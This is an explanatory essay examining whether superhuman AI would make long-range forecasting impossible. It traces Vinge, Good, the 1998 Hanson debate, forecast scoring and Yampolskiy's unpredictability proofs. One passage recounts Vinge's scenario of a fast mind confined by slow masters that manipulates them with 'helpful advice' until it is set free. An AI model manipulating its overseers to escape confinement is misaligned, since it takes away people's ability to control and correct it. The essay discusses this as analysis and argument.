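# Whether a technological singularity would make long-range forecasting of human affairs impossible

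## The claim and where it came from

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the transformation of the world that follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the term this meaning in the early 1980s. He held that people living before the singularity cannot foresee life after it. If he was right and the singularity is close, forecasts and plans for human affairs many decades ahead are mostly wasted effort. Vinge still saw a use for some long-range planning. In a 2007 talk, he considered a future without a singularity and recommended, as insurance for it, settlements off Earth that could survive indefinitely without supplies from home.

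### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is an obituary of the mathematician that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and did not make clear which of them supplied the word. He had also sent Robert Oppenheimer a first draft with the warning that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, which describes a break in history caused by speed alone and does not mention machines that think.

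On the next page of the obituary, Ulam writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

The part of the claim about thinking machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Writers now call this superintelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that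 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine starts an explosion only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and Good gives no reason to expect that. He also thought the gap between ordinary and superhuman machine ability would be small. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, he considered it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would yield an ultraintelligent one, but he did not derive this.

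Good said little about prediction, but what he did say anticipates Vinge. He was willing to guess what the first ultraintelligent machine would be like, and expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What Vinge argued

Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982 and first printed it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts the piece in its entry for *Singularity*. Writing partly about a problem he faced as an author, Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He joked that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world stays intelligible. He thereby conceded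 that the future could still be foreseen if something prevented superhuman intelligence.

The full statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
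- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence as most people understand it. Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for reaching superhumanity through better networks and interfaces, was very likely easier to achieve than artificial intelligence. His argument therefore does not depend on any one technology.

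Vinge gave two reasons to expect at least one of the routes to succeed, the steady improvement of computer hardware and competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He therefore stated flatly that if the singularity can happen, it will. But he also described how it might be impossible. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot have minds, or single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could put the hardware of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would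 also be the end of progress.

Vinge argued that superhuman minds, if they arrive, would drive progress themselves, and that this would include creating still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Suppose the first superhuman designers need two years to produce their successors, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. The waits of 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years add up to four, so an endless series of generations would fit into four years. Mathematicians would call that end point a singularity in the strict sense. Vinge's claim needs only a few quick generations, not a singularity of this kind. He wrote of an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve, however steep, never reaches infinity on any particular date.

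Vinge's main comparison is with the rise of humankind. Other animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would be to us as we are to other animals. He used the comparison to suggest both how quickly things would change and how little the people left behind would understand. The second point is the one that bears on forecasting, and Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the event.

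Vinge also separated "weak" from "strong" superhumanity, a distinction that many later retellings omit. A weakly superhuman mind is like ours but faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and tens of thousands of years of thinking in the few weeks before Vinge expected it to burn out. A strongly superhuman mind is different in kind. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind, even if sped up enormously, might gain no human insight from a thousand years of canine experience. People could not keep pace with a weakly superhuman mind, but they could in principle work through its reasoning afterwards. With a strongly superhuman mind, extra time might not help at all. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what comes after the singularity.

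Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had met the difficulty first. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond it. This account describes what a group of novelists could imagine, which is weaker support for the claim than evidence about what forecasters can estimate. Novelists need characters and daily life in detail, whereas a demographer may need only a single number. The SF Encyclopedia also records a reply from within the field that earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted today's networked, information-dense life. If that is so, the future can become unpredictable in this way without superhuman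 intelligence.

### The black hole

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a theory stops giving sensible results, usually because some quantity becomes infinite. The fraction 1/x has one at x = 0. In 1983 Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Brand (1999) explains in *The Singularity* that a large enough dying star collapses until nothing, including light, can escape its gravity. The edge of the region from which nothing returns is the event horizon. The singularity lies at the centre, where, as the physicist Stephen Hawking put it, the laws of science and our ability to predict break down.

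A black hole limits knowledge in two ways. At the centre, the theory breaks down. At the horizon, the theory may still hold, but an observer outside receives no signal from within. Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is closer to the failure at the centre. Characters in his fiction, whom Brand quotes, add that new models must replace the old ones and that these are "beyond our intelligence". So Vinge claimed that events would be unpredictable to forecasters with roughly the abilities people have now, not that events would become random or lawless. A clever enough mind might follow them quite well.

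### Three schools under one name

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" referred to several incompatible ideas. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can calculate with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future strange in ways that go beyond new gadgets. Its strong claim is that only a mind of equal or greater intelligence could know what a superhuman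 one will do, just as only a player as good as the chess computer Deep Blue could know its next move. The future after such minds would then be absolutely unpredictable. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core claim is the feedback loop and whose strong claim is that the loop runs very fast, producing minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who says nobody can predict what such minds will do, and Good's followers, who expect progress to depart from the old trend.

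A curve can predict the date of an event without predicting anything after it, which narrows the conflict. Vinge used curves this way, basing his expectation of superhuman intelligence largely on the hardware trend. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as a merger of humans and computers around 2045 and also as a break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Those two descriptions are consistent unless Kurzweil, or anyone else, extends the curve past the break.

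### The argument in premises

Vinge never wrote his case against long-range forecasting as a formal argument. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. People will create superhuman intelligence.
2. That intelligence will soon shape most of what happens.
3. People cannot predict what such minds will do.
4. No important part of human affairs stays outside their influence.
5. So long-range forecasting of human affairs, meaning forecasts that nobody can check for ten years or more, fails.

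The trend in hardware and the pressure of competition support premise 1. Premise 2 comes from the runaway. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that once the creative impetus no longer comes from us, what follows is "in some sense unknowable". Premise 3 rests on the comparison with animals and on strong superhumanity.

Premise 4 gets the least argument, and (5) does not follow without it. If superhuman minds shape most of what happens but leave some region, institution or community alone, forecasts about that remainder could survive. Vinge comes close to defending the premise when he argues against confinement. He describes a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, which is a few minutes of the masters', the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" that would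 incidentally set him free. This shows at most that people could not confine such a mind, not that it would then reach into everything. A passage near the end of the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), comes closer. In the best outcome he can imagine, people who chose to remain unaltered are treated benignly and perhaps even appear to be masters, but their lives still depend on what the greater minds decide.

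Premise 1 has a different weakness. If superhuman intelligence is likely but not certain, a forecaster can still make a conditional forecast of what will happen if it does not appear. Vinge's joke about nuclear war relies on such a forecast.

Vinge did not always state the conclusion in its strongest form either. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called his vision "very narrow" and said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. But his 1993 essay offers "best guesses" about the world after it, including extremely fast communication between minds, pieces of the self that can be copied and merged, and, in the most favorable version, lifetimes as long as the universe can be made to last. These guesses suggest he thought something could be known about that world. He also thought people could still choose the initial conditions,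 though he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may be unclear which nudge is the right one.

### The word in 2026

By December 2026 premise 1 has become much easier to believe. AI systems now produce results that human experts had long failed to reach. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model, Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the announcement among several from a single week. The people who build these systems now use Vinge's vocabulary. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote as head of OpenAI that "we are past the event horizon". Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that we have entered the singularity, a "point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). Electrek (2026) notes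 that Musk had earlier predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date. In October Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says he thinks we are in the singularity's early stages.

Musk uses the horizon to mean a point of no return, whereas Vinge used it to mean a limit on what anyone can foresee. Altman, too, has mostly used "singularity" to mean that AI has begun to improve itself, which is Good's idea. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that even this loop was still incomplete in August, with people choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computers. Altman's latest remarks are closer to Vinge's idea. On a podcast released on December 6, described in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*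 (Sanders, 2026), he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, so that they can still "make good predictions about the future". In the same conversation he predicted a much richer society and an end to the common cold.

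## What it would mean for the future to be unpredictable

Vinge called the world after the singularity "unknowable". People who say such a thing about the future may mean any of four claims:

- we do not know what will happen;
- we could not find out in advance, however hard we tried;
- we could not understand what will happen even if somebody told us;
- we can forecast what will happen only in outline.

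Someone who doesn't know what will happen can often find out with more work. A pollster who doesn't know who will win an election, for example, can question more voters. To say that nobody could find out is a much stronger claim, and the weather is the standard example. Chaotic systems amplify small uncertainties so much that predicting the weather fifty years ahead would require infinite knowledge of the present, down to "every beat of every butterfly's wing" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Yet the answer itself is easy to understand. Anyone could understand a time traveller's report that it rained in Vienna on a certain day in 2076.

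It is also possible to predict something without understanding it. A dog can learn to expect its owner home at six on weekdays, and be right nearly every time, though it could never understand what a salaried job is. So even if superhuman minds were beyond our understanding, it would not follow that we could forecast nothing about them.

Some limits on prediction apply to every mind. Physicists have found systems, including some that resemble ocean currents, whose long-run behavior is undecidable, so even perfect knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict it. Scientific American describes a proof by the computer scientist David Wolpert that, whatever the laws of physics, the inhabitants of a universe can neither learn nor compute certain facts about it. These results do little to support Vinge's argument, because they hold with or without superhuman minds, and people have always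 planned despite them.

Understanding can also come too late for forecasting, though historians could still use it. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post from July 1998, predicts that superintelligent minds will be understandable in principle and eventually in detail, but that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it comes. The post compares this to an old 8086 processor trying to break encryption keys that a far newer chip changes every day. This fits what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster.

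Forecasting in outline is the least demanding of the four and the most familiar. People predict when a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites a more surprising example from the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Nobody can work out the exact behavior of some of these automata faster than by running every step. For some of those, Israeli and Goldenfeld built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behavior and ignored the small-scale detail, which made the original systems predictable in outline though not cell by cell.

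### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did so and that Vinge answered them. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. The argument then continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

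Vinge noticed that the objections had changed. Most people he had talked to earlier doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. The 1998 commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, but disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas combined in the word "singularity". Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence means that greater-than-human minds appear, and Unpredictability means that we know little about the world afterwards and that such knowledge "cannot be had". Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom was "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. If fast progress and superintelligence arrive but forecasting still works, one can say either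 that no singularity happened or that Vinge misdescribed it. Bostrom considered this only a choice of words. Either way, Unpredictability needs its own argument, because evidence of rapid progress in AI does not establish it.

Bostrom also distinguished prediction from understanding. He wrote that people might never grasp what life would feel like to vastly enhanced minds, but could still usefully predict many aspects of how those minds would behave.

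The writer Damien Broderick reported in his own comment that Anders Sandberg, who studied computational neuroscience, had sorted the meanings of "singularity" differently. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. At the Inflexion Point, progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which we can neither predict nor understand much of what is going on. Sandberg thought that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance. A future we cannot predict may therefore involve no such transformation.

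One meaning of the singularity, the Inflexion Point, involves no loss of foresight. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) illustrates it with a simple model in which knowledge X grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where r sets the pace and K is the total that anyone can ever know. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K. A forecaster with good estimates of r and K could calculate the rest of the curve from there, so the period of fastest growth would be quite predictable. By 2009 Sandberg's list had grown to nine meanings. The entry for Vinge's meaning describes a future that people cannot predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience", which leaves open what they could predict with better knowledge.

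### What a vague forecast is worth

The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen proposed calling an event predictable if we do not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. By this standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman machines, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Predictions might become much less reliable, but people could at least exclude some possibilities. Nielsen was less confident about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast. This is a large concession, because long-range planning of human affairs is mostly about such institutions.

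Anyone can invent a forecast that favors some outcomes over others, so unequal probabilities alone are not enough. Statisticians check whether a forecaster's confidence is justified by scoring the forecast against what happened. One common rule gives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for a probability of one quarter. A forecaster who was certain receives no penalty if right and an infinite penalty if wrong.

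Suppose the question is how many people will be alive in a century, with four possible answers: more than today, fewer than today but over a billion, a billion or fewer, and none. A forecaster with no idea gives each answer 25 percent and pays 2 bits whatever happens. A second forecaster gives one answer 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. Suppose this forecaster is also calibrated, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The average cost is then

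0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 ≈ 1.36 bits.

The second forecaster's favorite fails three times in ten, and each failure brings a larger penalty than admitting ignorance would have. The forecast still lowers the average penalty by about 0.64 bits, which makes it useful though far from certain. Overconfidence can erase this gain. If the favorite came up only a quarter of the time, the same 70 percent forecast would have an average penalty of about 2.62 bits, worse than admitting ignorance. The forecast does better than admitting ignorance only if the favorite comes up more than about 47 percent of the time.

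The same arithmetic shows how someone can forecast the outline of events well without being able to predict the details. If each of the four answers is split into 1,024 more specific versions of events, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell, both forecasters need another 10 bits to identify the exact version, for a total of 12 bits against 11.36. The better forecaster still lacks about 95 percent of the information, but the outline forecast is as useful as before. Vinge's science-fiction writers needed the detail, so they could honestly report a wall.

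Nielsen's definition has a gap. The chance of human extinction is 25 percent if the four answers above are equally likely, but 50 percent if "some people" and "no people" are equally likely. Anyone who compares a forecast with ignorance therefore has to fix the list of outcomes first.

Yampolskiy uses a much stricter standard. He calls AI unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even when they know its final goals. Statistical forecasts could still beat chance, as the 70 percent forecaster does while failing this standard. He also distinguishes unpredictability from being unable to comprehend the system. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. When the event settles the question completely, that distance equals the penalty in the example,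 which is 0.51 bits if the favorite occurs and 3.32 if it does not.

Total unpredictability would mean that no forecaster, using any method, could do better than guessing on any question about the world after the singularity, however broad. A single exception would refute the claim. If the claim were true, people also could not tell whether an action taken beforehand makes a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Bostrom observed that people who believed this would have no reason to try to steer the singularity. Vinge did not believe it, at least when he wrote that people could still choose the initial conditions.

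Others who insist on unpredictability also stop short of saying that nothing can be predicted. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes "inherent unpredictability" part of the definition, then argues that we can expect profound changes and that waiting until superintelligence has emerged will probably be too late. Both claims are rough forecasts. Bostrom returned to the point in *The Future of Humanity*, where he agreed that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable but rejected a proposal to do without them. The proposal came from a paper on nanotechnology by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that preparing for the future requires a foundation of knowledge on which to act, not accurate prediction. They are right that a planner can manage without precise forecasts, but knowledge is a basis for action only if it indicates what the action will probably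 do, which is already a prediction.

### A wall, a fog or a horizon

Hanson wrote in his own comment that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp boundary like Vinge's "opaque wall". He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. If there is a wall, the 0.64 bits that the better forecaster saves should drop to zero for any date after superhuman minds arrive, even a year later, whereas in a fog the savings should shrink gradually, and faster for some questions than for others.

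The futurist Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer. He wrote that every prediction involves somebody estimating particular quantities for a particular time ahead. Forecasts of population or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but he thought they no longer captured how civilization develops, and nobody had a good model of the things that did. In this sense, the singularity had therefore already arrived for most people by 1998. Chislenko also thought that research organizations might come to model the whole system better than anyone before them, so the limit of prediction could differ between observers.

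This kind of horizon moves with the observer. The July 1998 post illustrates this with the example that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. But someone in 1890 could have predicted 1898 much better than anyone could a century earlier. Calling the future unpredictable therefore leaves out who is forecasting, what they want to know and how far ahead they are looking. Vinge's claim is more interesting than the familiar point that people cannot see a century ahead, because he predicts that the horizon will stop receding, at least for people with roughly today's abilities.

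### Vinge's reply

Vinge claimed that if technical progress continued for another few years, superhuman intelligence would become plausible, and that its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In the "mild form" of his position, which he considered very credible, a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable. In the strong form, superhuman minds would be unknowable to us. Hanson held that creatures with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge had no "killer argument" against this view, but his intuition still favored the strong form.

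Vinge also explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a point where a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. This is a weak condition. Newton's mechanics, for example, fails for objects moving near the speed of light, and physicists have a more complicated description that works there. Characters in Vinge's fiction had said that the new models would be beyond our intelligence. Without that claim, a model's failure is a reason to look for a better one.

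Vinge even described a superhuman mind that people might largely understand. He wrote that this "more level-headed view" had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Such a mind would coordinate vast amounts of information outside its awareness, but its top level, where it makes decisions, might be no deeper than a person. To others, it would seem like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition.

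In a short essay from 1996, which he attached to his reply, Vinge forecast the world after the singularity in outline. He wrote that it is "in a sense" beyond human knowing because its major players will be like gods compared with us. But he expected competition in it to resemble that of bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that losers often contribute to later solutions, or of business corporations, which can merge and split while their knowledge survives. He thought these were better guides than the way humans treat animals. Nielsen's definition requires only that some futures be considered more likely than others, and Vinge's forecast meets it even if it is wrong.

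The mild version also does not establish that forecasts would fail. It is mainly about how well people would understand new kinds of progress, and the dog waiting for its owner shows that accurate prediction is possible with poor understanding. Poor understanding would still make forecasts more likely to fail, because people often predict by understanding causes.

Hanson first accepted the weaker wording, telling the mailing list on September 7 that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. Vinge expected a comparable transformation within a few years of the first superhuman machines, which Hanson called a radical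 claim that few people endorsed. A limit a billion years away would not affect planners, but one a few decades away could make most long-range plans worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agreed with Vinge, also found the position too abstract to debate. In a message that Hanson quoted on September 11, he wrote that somebody would first have to add a specific model with assumptions that critics could challenge. Vinge did not supply one in his next message. He repeated his two statements and added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". He then ranked several scenarios for whether and how the singularity would come. His favorite was a very sudden takeoff from large numbers of small networked devices, and his second was that no singularity would come because engineers would never learn to manage complex software.

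Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The concept did not include Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend those opinions. The complaint is fair to the two statements. They leave the future unspecified, which is no reason to think that every forecast of it must fail. The strong version remained an intuition that no one in the discussion had refuted or done much to defend.

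A claim that threatens long-range planning has to be stronger than "less understandable" but can be much weaker than total unpredictability. One such claim is that once superhuman minds exist, forecasters with present human abilities will do no better than guessing ten or more years ahead, even on broad questions about human affairs, such as whether people survive, how many there are and who governs them. This claim is worth testing because evidence can count against it. Testing it also requires a comparison with a world without superhuman minds, because if forecasters there did no better than guessing on the same questions over the same period, the singularity would not make their forecasts any worse.

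## Whether people can predict minds smarter than their own

Vinge's third premise is that people cannot predict what superhuman minds will do. He supported it by comparing people with animals and by describing his own trouble as a novelist. Later writers added an argument from chess and an attempted proof. These arguments mostly concern the details of what a smarter mind would think or do, but a forecaster of human affairs often needs to know only the outcome.

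### The goldfish and the novelist

In *Vernor Vinge*, a Lightspeed interview, the novelist imagined bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. Twain would catch up in a day or two if somebody explained our world to him, and would probably have a good time, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they appeared. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would put unaltered people in the goldfish's position.

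Vinge's comparison of Twain with a fish is about explaining the modern world to a visitor, not forecasting it. Twain needed a guide because he could not have forecast most of what he saw, so even he is a poor forecaster. The comparison also assumes that superhuman minds would be as far above us as we are above fish, but the gap might be closer to the one between a modern reader and Twain. Vinge's main reason for expecting the larger gap, given in 1993, was that people can try out solutions in their heads while other animals mostly cannot. This is a good explanation of why humans outpaced animals, but it doesn't establish that another step of the same size is possible.

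Vinge did not always talk as if people would understand a post-singularity world no better than a goldfish understands a city. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, gives the full text of the *Wired* interview in which Vinge called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". But when Kelly offered him an imaginary round-trip ticket through time, Vinge chose to go fifty years ahead, by which time the singularity would have happened if he was right, and he expected to return with information that might be profitable. That information might have been only that the singularity had happened, but a goldfish would not return from a city with anything it could use.

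Vinge also made an exception for people who become smarter themselves. A friend in robotics told him that the new world would not be unintelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and Vinge agreed that people with sufficiently amplified minds could understand the world they were helping to make. This doesn't help anyone who has to plan now, because the better forecasts can't be made until those minds exist.

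Vinge had met the problem early in his writing career. "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with intelligence amplified by a computer link, and the obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. Vinge says in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that he never wrote that sequel, though people sometimes say that John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it. Vinge did once try "something similar", and Campbell turned it down, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

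Other writers have drawn from this a rule they call Vinge's Law, that a fictional character cannot be smarter than the author. Authors can partly get around it. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, plant the clue that a brilliant detective finds, or write that a genius cured a disease without describing the cure. But no author can supply the cure itself, or an argument better than any the author can think of.

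The rule limits what authors can write about a superior mind's thinking, but they can still describe some of the results. Those results become harder to describe as the changes accumulate. Vinge thought Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, was probably the most courageous attempt to take a reader into the singularity. He added that Stross did not seriously claim that the last part resembled such a world. Vinge dealt with the problem by setting stories in a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain regions, which he admitted was a magical assumption.

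### Predicting a better player

Chess offers a more exact version of the argument. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anybody who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The programmers could not play at that level, so by building a machine that could, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves in their own heads.

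The principle applies only where a task is too complicated for perfect play. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Chess, business and war are all far too complicated for perfect play.

Yampolskiy turned the same idea into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

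If the proof works, it rules out foreseeing every decision a smarter mind makes, but not foreseeing nine in ten. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster who has just lost a queen will capture the opponent's queen in return, without being as skilled as the grandmaster. The grandmaster's greater skill lies in the moves the beginner fails to foresee, which may be few. The proof therefore establishes unpredictability only by Yampolskiy's strict standard, which a forecaster can fail to meet while still beating chance. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which repeats the proof, adds that unpredictability limits how well statistical forecasts can do, most of all for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

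The argument that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be equally smart also assumes that the person works without help. A reader of Arbital's page objected that anyone could, in principle, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper to find its next move. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. A person who spent one second on each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes, which is far too slow to predict a move before Deep Blue plays it.

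A second computer could predict the program's moves much more quickly by running a copy, because a copy of a deterministic program makes the same move as the original when given the same position. Arbital allows for this by restricting its claim to prediction "without machine aid". The restriction matters because forecasters do use machines, but copying would give little help with forecasts decades ahead. The copy would need the same information as the original, including everything that had happened to it in the meantime, and nobody can run a copy of a mind that does not exist yet.

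### Whether people are already general enough

In 1998, Robin Hanson argued against the goldfish comparison, denying that minds form a single ranking in which each is baffled by any much smarter one. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Hanson thought that humans became general systems when they acquired general language. A goldfish cannot understand us because it cannot understand anything abstractly. On this view, understanding a smarter mind depends on being able to think in abstractions and on knowing about minds in general, and people have made a good start on both.

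Hanson cited quantum computers as an example of how fast people can absorb a strange idea, since researchers had learned a great deal about them after only a few years of serious study. He also pointed out that groups understand things that no single member does. He thought that CYC, a computer system with a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, could already understand most things explained to it in enough detail. That example is less convincing, since many people would not say that a system understands statements just because it can store them and draw conclusions from them.

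Humans crossed one such line, but there may be another. In his reply to Vinge, Hanson granted that higher technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from ours, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain the necessary concepts to us. However, a forecaster would need to learn those concepts before the events, and that takes time and a willing teacher.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, gave a reason to doubt that any higher line exists. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape. He proved that one of them, a universal machine, can do the work of any other, given the right instructions. A person with enough paper can follow such instructions too. People who believe in thinking machines usually believe that a computer could reproduce a human mind, and Sullivan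 argued in *Re: The Singularity*, the mailing-list post from July 1998, that the reverse also holds: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." In his later comment, he compared the gap between superhuman minds and ours to the gap between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. He compared a difference in kind to the difference between any computer and a wristwatch, and thought that believing in such a difference between superhuman minds and ours was purely a matter of faith.

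Turing's result is about what a machine can compute, and emulating a mind is not the same as understanding it. A clerk who follows a program's instructions on paper gets the right output but may have no idea what it means. Sullivan allowed for ideas that people lack the memory to hold together, and judging by his numbers, this could matter a lot, since sixteen megabytes is 4,096 times four kilobytes. A program that needs the larger memory will not run on the smaller machine unless somebody adds storage, and then it runs very slowly. If Sullivan is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity is only a matter of size and speed. The calculation for Deep Blue shows that speed alone can be enough to make a forecaster fail.

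Sullivan also thought Vinge was worried that science-fiction writers would be unable to imagine any possibilities, rather than that they would predict wrongly, which they do all the time. Sullivan saw no sign of this problem, since he and Hanson could imagine "lots and lots" of possibilities. With enough practice, he wrote, they might come close to what happens, though they would not know it ahead of time. That would satisfy a novelist, but a planner who has a hundred scenarios, one of them accurate, still needs some way to tell which ones deserve more weight.

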